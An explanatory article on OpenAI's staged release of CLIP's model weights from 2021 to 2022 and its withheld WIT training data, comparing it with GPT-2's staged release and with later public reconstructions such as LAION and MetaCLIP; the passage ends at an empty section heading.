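# How OpenAI released CLIP: model weights in stages, training data withheld (2021–2022)

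## What CLIP is and which versions were released when

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that scores how well a text matches an image. OpenAI announced it on 5 January 2021 and released two trained versions. Seven more followed, the last in April 2022. CLIP is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run or modify it. But OpenAI has never published the training data, which consists of 400 million pairs of images and texts. Other developers later built the weights into their own systems, including the image generator Stable Diffusion.

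### Learning to match texts with images

Image classifiers before CLIP mostly learned from photographs that people had labelled by hand. For ImageNet, one of the largest such collections, more than 25,000 workers sorted 14 million images into 22,000 categories, according to OpenAI's January 2021 announcement, *CLIP*. A network trained on the usual ImageNet task can choose only among 1,000 of those categories. OpenAI instead trained CLIP on images from the internet and the text that people had already put next to them.

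CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector of 512 to 1,024 numbers depending on the version. Within a version, both encoders produce vectors of the same length, so an image can be compared directly with a text. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

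*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim, Hallacy et al., 2021), the paper that presents the method, describes training in batches of N images and the N texts that came with them. The encoders embed the images and texts, and every image is compared with every text, which gives N² similarities. N of these belong to true pairs, and the other N² − N belong to false pairs, which match an image with another image's text. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities of the true pairs and lower those of the false ones. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared 32,768 true pairs with more than a billion false ones.

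Write cᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity between image i and text j, and s for a scaling factor. The quantity that training makes as small as possible is then

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(s·cᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s·cᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(s·cᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s·cⱼᵢ) ) ]

The fraction inside the first logarithm is the probability the model assigns to the right text, out of all N, given image i. The fraction inside the second is the probability it assigns to the right image given text i. Each half is a standard cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a classifier for putting too little probability on the right answer. The loss is called symmetric because the formula averages the two directions. A model that spread its probability evenly over 32,768 candidates would have a loss of ln 32,768, about 10.4, while one that put nearly all of it on the right match would have a loss close to 0.

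The method would not work without the factor s, because cosine similarities only range from −1 to 1. Suppose the right text had a similarity of 1 and all 32,767 wrong ones had −1, which is better than any real model could do. With s equal to 1, the right text would still get a probability of only about 0.02%. The model therefore learns s along with its other parameters, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable.

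OpenAI had first tried training a network to look at an image and predict the words of its text, but that approach scaled badly. In small and medium-sized experiments, the matching task needed only a tenth to a quarter as much computation to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet. A caption can be worded in many ways, and a model that only has to pick the right one from a set does not need to predict the exact wording.

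### From matching to classifying

Because CLIP can match an image to the right caption, it can also sort images into categories it was never specifically trained to recognise. To separate photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, a user gives the text encoder two sentences, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and checks which embedding is closer to that of the image. This is called zero-shot classification, because the user defines the categories only in text and supplies no labelled examples. The user computes the text embeddings once, and each new image then requires one pass through the image encoder and one comparison per category.

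To turn similarities into percentages, the released models multiply each cosine by 100 (the cap on s) and apply the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum. Take an image whose similarity to "a photo of a dog" is 0.25 and to "a photo of a cat" 0.20. The scaled scores are 25 and 20, and the probability of the dog is

exp(25) / (exp(25) + exp(20)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5)) ≈ 99.3%

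which leaves about 0.7% for the cat. Without the factor of 100, the same two similarities would give 51% and 49%. The sample code in OpenAI's *CLIP* repository on GitHub shows the same effect. It compares a picture of a diagram with the texts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and the first gets 99.3%. Working backwards, its cosine similarity was only about 0.055 above that of the runner-up.

A score of 99.3% means that one text fits the image clearly better than the others on the list, not that the text is right. If the list contained only texts about dogs and cats, a picture of a bicycle would still be scored as some mixture of the two. The choice of labels can change the results a great deal. OpenAI classified photographs of faces using labels for race and a few offensive terms such as "criminal" and "animal", and CLIP put people aged 20 or under into one of the offensive categories about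 32.3% of the time. When OpenAI added the label "child", without changing the model, the rate fell to about 8.7%.

CLIP's zero-shot accuracy varies widely with the task. It did only slightly better than random guessing at counting objects in a picture. It reached 88% on handwritten digits, compared with 99.75% for people. Its best-known result is on ImageNet, where the strongest version matched the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on.

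### The nine checkpoints

OpenAI trained CLIP in several sizes and published each as a checkpoint, a single downloadable file of weights. The checkpoints are named after their image encoders. RN50 and RN101 are ResNets with 50 and 101 layers, an older type of image network. RN50x4, RN50x16 and RN50x64 are enlarged versions that need roughly 4, 16 and 64 times the computation of a ResNet-50. ViT stands for Vision Transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. B and L mean "base" and "large", and the number after the slash is the width of a patch in pixels. The parameter counts below cover both the image and text encoders, and the accuracies are the zero-shot ImageNet results that Radford and colleagues report.

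| Released | Checkpoint | Image resolution (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | RN50 | 224 × 224 | 102 | 59.6% |
| January 2021 | ViT-B/32 | 224 × 224 | 151 | 63.2% |
| March 2021 | RN101 | 224 × 224 | 120 | 62.2% |
| March 2021 | RN50x4 | 288 × 288 | 178 | 65.8% |
| July 2021 | RN50x16 | 384 × 384 | 291 | 70.5% |
| July 2021 | ViT-B/16 | 224 × 224 | 150 | 68.6% |
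| January 2022 | RN50x64 | 448 × 448 | 623 | 73.6% |
| January 2022 | ViT-L/14 | 224 × 224 | 428 | 75.3% |
| April 2022 | ViT-L/14@336px | 336 × 336 | 428 | 76.2% |

The bottom row shows the model behind the headline result. When OpenAI announced in January 2021 that CLIP matched ResNet-50, the better of the two released checkpoints was 13 percentage points short of that mark. Nobody outside the company could download the version that reached it for another 15 months. In the February 2021 abstract, Radford and colleagues state that they release their code and "pre-trained model weights", but this was true of only two of the nine checkpoints. A reader of the abstract alone would probably not have guessed that the best model was missing.

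The paper already contains test results for all nine models, so OpenAI had them in early 2021 and training time does not explain the wait. On Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI's *Model Card* for ViT-L/14 also gives January 2021 as the model's date, a year before its release. The card for ViT-B/32, which did come out that month, gives the same date. OpenAI was holding back finished models. In the original model card on GitHub, it calls this a "staged release process", a phrase missing from the modified copy on Hugging Face. In a staged release, a developer publishes versions one after another, usually the smaller ones first, and watches for harm in between.

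OpenAI released the CLIP models only loosely in order of size. ViT-B/16 came out six months after ViT-B/32 but has no more parameters. It divides the same image into 196 patches instead of 49, which captures finer detail but requires more computation. RN50x64 is by far the largest of the nine models and took the most computing power to train, using 592 graphics processors for 18 days, compared with 256 for 12 days for ViT-L/14. OpenAI released these two in the same month, although RN50x64 is less accurate. The release order follows accuracy more closely than size, with the best publicly available model improving at every stage, from 63.2% to 65.8%, 70.5%, 75.3% and finally 76.2%.

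Some releases improved performance far more than others, though. ViT-L/14@336px is ViT-L/14 after a short extra round of training on larger images, and it scores less than one point higher. Anyone who wanted a CLIP model close to the best therefore had to wait 12 months, and the best one, released three months later, was only slightly better.

*Picking on the Same Person (2022)*, a study of whether AI systems that share components fail the same people, fine-tuned ViT-B/16 and described it as "the largest publicly available CLIP model at the time of writing". ViT-B/16 was the largest public CLIP Vision Transformer only from July 2021 to January 2022. The study appeared in November 2022, ten months after the larger ViT-L/14 was released.

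### What came with the weights

According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, OpenAI created the GitHub repository on 16 December 2020, about three weeks before the announcement, and put it under the MIT licence. The repository is under 9 megabytes, while the checkpoints range from 244 megabytes to about 1.3 gigabytes. The code downloads the weights from elsewhere when a user requests a model by name, and another command lists the available names. OpenAI could therefore add a stage by uploading a file and extending the list, without requiring users to install a new kind of software.

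The code is for inference, or running a finished model. It loads a checkpoint, prepares images and texts, and returns embeddings or similarity scores. It can run without a graphics processor. Two longer examples in the README show zero-shot classification and a linear probe, in which the user fits a simple classifier to CLIP's image embeddings using labelled images. The release also includes a model card, which briefly describes the data and lists the intended uses, benchmarks, and known limits and biases.

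OpenAI did not release the dataset or the full code with which it trained the models. *Foundational Models Defining a New Era in Vision (2023)*, a survey of the field, treats both gaps as limits on how well outsiders can study CLIP. The missing dataset is the more serious gap. Radford and colleagues print the core of the training procedure as a few lines of pseudocode, and a competent team can write the rest, as the developers of OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation, had done by July 2021. But a description of the method cannot replace 400 million particular images and texts, and OpenAI states in the model card that it "will not be releasing the dataset".

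The model card also rules out uses that the licence permits. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software, provided they keep the copyright notice. In the card, OpenAI calls CLIP a research output and says "any deployed use case of the model", commercial or not, is currently out of scope. Surveillance and facial recognition are always out of scope, however well the model performs. The licence contains none of these limits, so the card is only advice. Hugging Face has counted 6.4 million downloads of ViT-L/14 in a single month. Many of those must be automated, since programs often download a model again each time they start, but so high a figure makes it unlikely that only researchers use the model.

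## Why OpenAI staged the release, compared with GPT-2

Before CLIP, OpenAI had staged the release of GPT-2, a language model that continues a text one word at a time. It published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and at each stage it explained its concerns and what it had learned. OpenAI also released CLIP in stages but published much less of its reasoning. The GPT-2 release is therefore the best evidence of what OpenAI meant by a staged release, though it doesn't prove why OpenAI staged CLIP.

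### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. The announcement lists the malicious uses OpenAI could foresee: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore released only a small version, about 8% the size of the full model.

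It did not yet call this a staged release. In February OpenAI wrote that it was not releasing the trained model and would discuss the decision again in six months. The plan to publish larger and larger versions came in May, along with the second size. In the end the four versions, with 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million parameters, came out in February, May, August and November. (OpenAI at first gave the three smaller counts as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

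OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but argued that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

In May OpenAI also published the factors behind its decision to release the second version. They included how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human work this took, how soon others were likely to replicate the model, signs of actual use, demand for beneficial uses, and the views of outside experts. OpenAI judged the second version riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model, and thought that many other groups could already train something similar. It set no thresholds for these factors, such as how much misuse would have stopped the next release.

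OpenAI reported that by August four research partners were studying both the third version and the unreleased full model. Cornell University tested how readily people believed GPT-2's text. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how terrorists and extremists might use the model, and the University of Oregon studied its biases. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect the model's output after someone retrained the model on a particular subject. OpenAI said that a bad finding from a partner, or malicious use of the third version, could change its plan to release the full model.

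In one group of readers in Cornell's research, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out some of the better samples. This result made OpenAI more cautious. In November, OpenAI reported Cornell's credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the second version, 6.72 for the third and 6.91 for the full model. The last increase in size added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the one before, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release the full model.

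The Middlebury researchers, however, showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but that accuracy is less useful when few articles are machine-written. If 100 out of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it catches 95 of the fakes but also flags 495 genuine articles, so more than four in five of its alarms are false. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

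OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence" of actual misuse of GPT-2. It had come across discussions of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or cases. This is reassuring about the smaller versions but is weaker evidence about the full model, because OpenAI itself thought misuse would become more likely as the text became more coherent, and it admitted that it could not know of every threat. The credibility scores for the full model came from partners with private access, so OpenAI could have obtained them without any public stages. The stages gave OpenAI a chance to watch the public use the weaker models.

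By November, other organisations had released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, saying it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

### The case against withholding GPT-2

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, and some dismissed the staged release as a publicity stunt. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had emailed selected journalists before the announcement. It suggested a duller headline for their stories: "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator." Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which had also staged the release of a similar model, Grover. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted" (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

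Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that publicity protects people better than secrecy does. Forged photographs fool fewer people once everyone has heard of Photoshop, and Zhang expected the same of machine-written text. He contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which governments have to restrict because knowing about them does not protect anyone from fallout. His argument is weaker for spam and phishing, where the sender needs to fool only a few recipients. Zhang also objected that other researchers could not check or build on a model they did not have. He was willing to accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date, but it never did. In August it still promised the full model only conditionally and "in a few months".

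A more practical objection was the cost of copying GPT-2. Within days of the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published by the teaching group fast.ai, estimated that a month of rented computing to train such a model would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. By the end of August, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling had trained their own version, using about $50,000 worth of computing provided by Google. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported results similar to OpenAI's on most test datasets and released their weights. They argued that models of this kind were also the best tools for detecting fake text, so withholding them hindered detection.

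*Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* describes another copy with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched GPT-2 in most technical details but performed significantly worse. Copying the model took money and some skill, but not much of either by the standards of a company or a government, so OpenAI's delay probably held up casual users more than well-funded ones.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the staged release was about more than GPT-2. He told MIT Technology Review that if researchers ever built artificial general intelligence, they would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, partly agreed. She thought staging had achieved little for GPT-2 because the model was so easy to replicate, but that others might now see it as an option. OpenAI later released CLIP's model weights in stages too.

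### What OpenAI said about releasing CLIP

OpenAI made its clearest statement about the larger CLIP models in March 2021, two months after the launch, in a post about multimodal neurons. These are units in the network that respond to the same idea in photographs, drawings and written words. OpenAI wrote that it was "still determining if and how we would release large versions of CLIP", and hoped that outside research on the released versions would inform its decision. It had therefore not committed to the later stages or set a fixed timetable for them.

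The post also contains the only documented reason for a particular stage. OpenAI had studied the neurons of RN50x4, and it released that model and RN101 so that others could do similar research. It did so even though it had found that RN50x4 has a neuron that associates the Middle East with terrorism, and another that responds both to dark-skinned people and to gorillas. The model is also open to typographic attacks, which require only pen and paper and use words or symbols in a picture to mislead it. For example, enough dollar signs can make it classify a dog as a piggy bank.

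OpenAI feared that GPT-2 would be useful to people with bad intentions, whereas CLIP's flaws, such as mistaking a dog for a piggy bank, make it unreliable for anyone who depends on it. These flaws are more a reason to warn users and invite research than to keep the weights secret.

OpenAI has given no known reason for the releases of July 2021, January 2022 and April 2022. It lists them in the model card without explaining why it considered each set of models ready.

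### The harm tests

OpenAI's tests give a better idea of what it feared from CLIP. Radford and colleagues took 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a dataset of faces balanced by race, gender and age, and had CLIP choose among 21 labels for each. Fourteen labels combined one of seven races with a gender. The rest were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

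CLIP gave one of the four non-human labels to 4.9% of all faces, but to 14.4% of Black people's faces. No other group had a rate above 7.6%. It gave one of the three crime labels to 16.5% of men's faces and 9.8% of women's. By race, the crime-label rates were 24.9% for white people, 24.4% for Indian people, 16.4% for Black people and 1.3% for East Asian people.

Adding the label "child" made offensive labels much rarer among people aged 20 or under, especially the youngest. The rate fell from 35.0% to 4.3% for children aged 3 to 9, and from 29.5% to 14.7% for those aged 10 to 19. It barely changed for adults. The new label probably helped because none of the original ones suited a small child, and CLIP has to choose from the list it is given. Whoever writes that list therefore controls much of the harm, and OpenAI cannot check the lists people use once it has released the weights.

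*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger et al., August 2021) identifies the model in this test as ViT-L/14, which OpenAI did not release until five months later. Outsiders could not repeat the test on that model until then, and the published figures did not cover the smaller models they could download.

OpenAI compared how well several sizes of CLIP recognised celebrities. It showed each model photographs from the CelebA dataset and a list of names, without training it for the task. The figures are the percentages of photographs that each model matched with the right name.

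| Model | Released | 100 names | 1,000 names | 2,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | March 2021 | 52.8% | 38.1% | 37.3% |
| RN50x16 | July 2021 | 52.7% | 37.4% | 36.3% |
| RN50x64 | January 2022 | 56.4% | 39.5% | 38.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | January 2022 | 59.2% | 43.3% | 42.2% |

Random guessing would be right 1% of the time with 100 names, so CLIP had clearly learned many faces and names from the web. Radford and colleagues noted that commercial systems such as Google's did better, but expected future models to need fewer pictures of a person to learn a name. The table gives little evidence that this risk determined the order of release. RN50x16 was no better at the task than RN50x4, yet OpenAI held it back four months longer. Even ViT-L/14 scored only 6.4 percentage points higher than a model that had been public since March 2021.

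OpenAI also tested CLIP on 515 images from surveillance cameras, and it picked the right description of the scene 91.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51.1% when OpenAI added a nearly correct description to the choices, such as a car park with a red car instead of a white one. On small details, such as whether a person was standing in a corner, CLIP did little better than chance. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP had limited appeal for common surveillance tasks, which specialised systems already did better, but that it could let people with less skill do unusual ones.

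None of these tests had a passing score. Agarwal and colleagues asked what "sufficiently safe behaviour" would look like for such a model but did not answer. They also warned that it was inaccurate, and potentially dangerous, to call a model better just because it was more accurate. OpenAI later released the more accurate models without publishing new harm tests.

### What force the model card has

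In the model card, OpenAI ruled out deployment because CLIP's performance varies so much with the choice of labels that every use needs its own testing. It advised against even image search in a restricted setting unless the user had first tested the model thoroughly on a fixed set of labels. The card rules out deployment only "currently", so OpenAI could allow it later. The rule against surveillance and facial recognition is permanent, although OpenAI gave a temporary reason for it, the current lack of testing norms and checks to ensure fair use.

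Users can download the weights without accepting anything in the model card, and the MIT licence allows commercial use. A careful company can learn from the card what OpenAI has not tested, and critics can cite it when something goes wrong, but it gives OpenAI no clear way to stop anyone who ignores it. For GPT-2, OpenAI had drawn up a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing unreleased models with partners.

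The MIT licence may not cover the weights. *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)*, a third-party page on Hugging Face, lists their licence as unknown because the MIT licence applies to the GitHub repository, while OpenAI serves the weights from elsewhere without a separate licence statement. If the MIT licence covers only the code, users lack explicit permission to use the weights, but that alone would not make the card's advice contractually binding.

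### The two releases compared

| | GPT-2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Fake news, impersonation, online abuse and spam on a large scale | Biased or offensive labels, surveillance, identification of people, untested deployment |
| Time between stages | About three months each, nine in total | Two, four, six and three months, 15 in total |
| Criteria for the next stage | A published list of factors, without thresholds | None published |
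| Monitoring | A watch for misuse, and four named partners with access to the full model | A general invitation to researchers |
| Final report | Five findings, in November 2019 | None known |

Little is documented about why OpenAI staged CLIP's release. In March 2021, it released two models to support research and had not decided whether to publish the large ones. It may also have wanted to give society time to prepare, as it did with GPT-2, but this is an inference.

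It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI had similar reasons for staging both releases, because some of the same people worked on both. Alec Radford and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and the CLIP paper. Miles Brundage, listed first on the May 2019 update about staged release, co-wrote *Evaluating CLIP*. Outside replication may also have mattered. OpenAI had counted it as a factor for GPT-2, and the developers of OpenCLIP had working training code by July 2021. Commercial motives are also possible, and OpenAI's published statements do not establish which of these reasons applied.

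The most important difference is that OpenAI published no criteria for stopping CLIP's staged release, so outsiders could see only that a new file had appeared. For GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI had described what might make it stop, and outsiders could argue about whether that had happened.

### Later open-weight models

OpenAI did not make staging its standard practice. In September 2022, five months after the last CLIP checkpoint, it released the speech recognition model Whisper in five sizes at once. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, on the same day. Two months later it did the same with both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard, a version for classifying content.

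OpenAI did its main risk test of gpt-oss before release. It retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, as a malicious user might, and concluded that even this version stayed below the level its safety policy classes as high. Such a test covers only the dangers OpenAI thinks of in advance, whereas a staged release can reveal unexpected ones. But a company that finds a problem after publishing weights can only hold back the next model, because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

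## The training data OpenAI kept private

OpenAI calls CLIP's 400 million training pairs WebImageText, or WIT. (Google's public WIT dataset, based on Wikipedia, is unrelated.) OpenAI described how it collected the pairs, but *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) notes that WIT is still unreleased and that most attempts to replicate CLIP rely on a public substitute called LAION.

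### How OpenAI built WIT

OpenAI made its own dataset because the public ones were too small. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the best hand-labelled collections had about 100,000 training photographs each. YFCC100M had 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, but many of their titles were automatic file names and many descriptions only recorded the camera's exposure settings. When OpenAI kept only the photographs with a title or description in ordinary English, 15 million remained.

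To build WIT, OpenAI drew up a list of 500,000 queries and looked for image-text pairs whose text contained one of them. The list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. OpenAI added pairs of words with high pointwise mutual information, meaning they appear together far more often than their separate frequencies would predict, as "Hong" and "Kong" do. It then added the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, and finally any missing entries from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.

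OpenAI included at most 20,000 pairs per query, so that common words would not crowd out rare ones. If every query had reached the limit, WIT could have held 10 billion pairs. It holds 400 million, an average of 800 per query, so most queries must have returned far fewer than 20,000.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the contents

In the model card, OpenAI says that it got the data by "crawling a handful of websites" and from existing datasets such as YFCC100M. It crawled only sites that had policies against excessively violent and adult images and allowed it to filter such images out. It also warns that the data over-represents developed countries and younger, male internet users. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) quotes a GitHub reply in which one of the dataset's creators says that the text in a pair is usually the image's title and description joined together,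 a sentence or two long, and not the whole web page.

Outsiders can identify only the Flickr photographs. OpenAI's *The YFCC100M Subset* links to an index of the 14,829,396 images with usable English text. OpenAI trained a model on these alone and found that it performed about as well as one trained on an equal amount of WIT. If WIT contains all of these images, they make up 3.7% of it.

OpenAI also checked whether WIT contained images from the benchmarks it used to test CLIP, since a model may do well on pictures it was trained on. It ran a duplicate detector on 35 test datasets and compared CLIP's accuracy on each full dataset with its accuracy on the images that had no detected duplicate in WIT. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the detector found no overlap in nine datasets. The largest overlap, 21.5%, was in a test of guessing where a photograph was taken, which used pictures from YFCC100M.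 Duplicates raised accuracy on any full dataset by at most 0.6 percentage points. This supports CLIP's published results, but only OpenAI could run the check, and Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how many duplicates the detector missed.

OpenAI did not name the other websites or publish the images, their addresses or the list of queries. It also did not explain how it filtered out violent and adult images. Its two accounts of the filtering are hard to reconcile, since Radford and colleagues call the pairs "unfiltered and uncurated", while the model card mentions filtering. Perhaps Radford and colleagues meant only that nobody had judged the pairs one by one.

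The weights provide some indirect evidence of what the training data contained. Birhane and colleagues point to a unit in RN50x4 that appears to respond to pornography, and suggest that OpenAI may not have removed all such images. The data probably did include something of the kind, because the network would have been unlikely to learn the pattern otherwise. But one unit is not enough to determine how many explicit images WIT contains, or whether they came from sites with the policies OpenAI describes.

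### The reason for withholding it

In the model card, OpenAI says it will not release the dataset because it does not intend it to be the basis for "any commercial or deployed model". This is a weak reason for withholding the data while publishing the weights. A company that wants a product needs the trained model, which OpenAI released. The weights also retain much of what was in the pictures, and OpenAI's own tests showed that this includes the faces and names of celebrities. OpenAI addressed the risk of deploying the weights by advising against it, and it could have done the same for the data.

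Because OpenAI withheld WIT, others could not train new models on it directly, but they could still use the released weights to select replacement data, as LAION did to build its datasets.

OpenAI had treated GPT-2's training data in much the same way. It never released WebText, the text of the 8 million web pages used to train GPT-2, even after it had published the full model. But it gave more detail about where the text came from than it did for WIT. It had collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points, and it published a list of the 1,000 most common sites. The Reddit rule was specific enough for the two Brown University students who copied GPT-2 to collect a similar set of pages. Nobody could follow OpenAI's method for WIT as closely, because YFCC100M was the only source it named.

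Outsiders have suggested other motives. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie et al., 2024) mentions copyright as a common reason for keeping training data private. OpenAI may also have been concerned about privacy, since people in web photographs have seldom agreed to the use of their images for training, or about a rival training a competing model on WIT. These explanations are plausible, but OpenAI gives none of them in the model card.

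### A substitute filtered by CLIP

LAION is a nonprofit organisation that publishes open datasets and models. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) explain in *LAION-400M* that no public dataset was large enough to train a model like CLIP from scratch. To make one, they searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text. Alt-text is a description that a page's author can attach to an image for people using screen readers, and search engines read it too. It is often useless for training because many authors leave it vague or fill it with keywords to attract searches.

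LAION therefore used OpenAI's CLIP model to filter its image-text pairs. It computed the cosine similarity between each image and its text and discarded pairs that scored below 0.3, leaving about 414 million.

For *LAION-5B* (2022), Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues did the same with 50 billion pairs. They lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English pairs and used 0.26, with a multilingual version of CLIP, for the rest. This removed about 90% of the pairs. The remaining 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion are in English, form the largest public dataset of its kind. They filtered the English pairs with ViT-B/32, the least accurate of OpenAI's CLIP Vision Transformers, because OpenAI was releasing its models in stages and had not yet released the larger ones when they started. They kept using it for consistency.

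A stronger filter might not have improved the result. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which more accurate CLIP models did not always select better training data. Any version of CLIP would still have passed on what it had learned from WIT about which words and images belong together. Xu and colleagues call this a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. LAION selected its public data with a model whose training data nobody outside OpenAI could examine.

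The filter can make serious mistakes. Birhane and colleagues gave CLIP a photograph of Eileen Collins, the first woman to pilot a space shuttle. A text describing her as an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, while one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION-400M's threshold would have excluded the first text and kept the second. Birhane and colleagues wrote these texts themselves, so the example doesn't show how often the filter makes such mistakes.

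Models trained on the substitute dataset, LAION-400M, came close to OpenAI's on ImageNet. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 reached 62.9%, against the 63.2% OpenAI had reported. The gap was wider for ViT-L/14, which reached 72.8% against OpenAI's 75.5%. Xu and colleagues tested both sets of models alongside models trained on MetaCLIP, their own reconstruction of OpenAI's data. Their scores for OpenAI's models differ from those OpenAI reported by 0.2 or 0.3 points.

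| Training data (about 400 million pairs each) | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIT (OpenAI) | 63.4% | 68.3% | 75.5% |
| LAION-400M (OpenCLIP) | 62.9% | 67.0% | 72.8% |
| MetaCLIP | 65.5% | 70.8% | 76.2% |

ImageNet accuracy slightly understates the quality of LAION-400M. Averaged over 26 tasks, the two smaller OpenCLIP models trained on it beat OpenAI's by about one point, and only ViT-L/14 fell behind. When trained on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 reached 75.3% on ImageNet. This closed the gap with OpenAI's model, but it took nearly six times as many image-text pairs as OpenAI had used.

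### Rebuilding the method without CLIP

Xu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to reconstruct OpenAI's method instead of filtering data with CLIP. They rebuilt the query list from 251,465 Wikipedia words, 100,646 word pairs, 61,235 article titles and 86,654 WordNet entries. OpenAI had not published the cut-offs for word pairs and titles, so they chose values that brought the total to 500,000. They also did not know which websites OpenAI had used, and took their image-text pairs from Common Crawl.

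Their search of English alt-text produced 1.6 billion pairs. About 16,000 entries, or 3% of the list, accounted for roughly 95% of all matches. "Photo" alone had 54 million matches, while 114,000 entries had none.

MetaCLIP enforces the limit of 20,000 by random sampling. An entry with n matches selects each of its texts with probability 20,000/n, or with certainty if n is below 20,000, and a text stays in the dataset if at least one of its entries selects it. For a text that matches k entries, with n₁ to nₖ matches each, the chance of being kept is

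P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ), where pᵢ = min(1, 20,000/nᵢ)

A text that matches only "photo" has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being kept. If it also contains the name of a rare bird with 5,000 matches, it is certain to be kept. The procedure discards most of the uninformative captions without using the images.

This balancing improved accuracy considerably when Xu and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on several versions of the data, using the same amount of computation each time. Random English pairs gave 57.4% on ImageNet. Pairs that matched the query list gave 60.8%, and balancing them raised the result to 65.5%. Training on the whole unbalanced pool, which was four times as large, gave only 61.9%. Limits of 15,000 and 35,000 did no better than OpenAI's 20,000.

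A few sentences in OpenAI's paper therefore contained much of what others needed to match CLIP, though no one showed this until 2023. However, MetaCLIP's pairs come from different sources than WIT's, and some are from web pages archived as late as January 2023, two years after CLIP came out. MetaCLIP's higher scores show that the method works on public data, but not that WIT was poorly made.

In July 2025, Chuang, Li and colleagues extended the method to more than 300 languages in *MetaCLIP 2*. Because the amount of text varies widely between languages, they set a separate limit for each, so that rare entries supply about 6% of the matches in every language, as in the English data. Adding the other languages raised the English ImageNet accuracy of a large model, ViT-H/14, from 80.5% to 81.3%. ViT-L/14, the largest Vision Transformer size OpenAI had used, still did worse in English when trained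 on all the languages than when trained on English alone.

Ging, Walter and colleagues (2025) used far less data in *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training*. They generated queries from WordNet and Wikidata, a public database of facts, and sent them to commercial image search engines. They collected 33 million images for about $10,000 in search fees, and a ViT-B/32 trained on these images reached 61.5% on ImageNet. This approach avoids CLIP filtering but relies on the search engines, whose methods are also private, to match images with words.

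Public datasets also shrink as images go offline. LAION distributes image addresses rather than the images themselves, as does DataComp, a 2023 benchmark for methods of selecting training data. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) used DataComp's smallest pool, but only 8.77 million of its 12.8 million pairs were still retrievable. That study's standard baseline was still filtering with OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

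### What outsiders found in the public datasets

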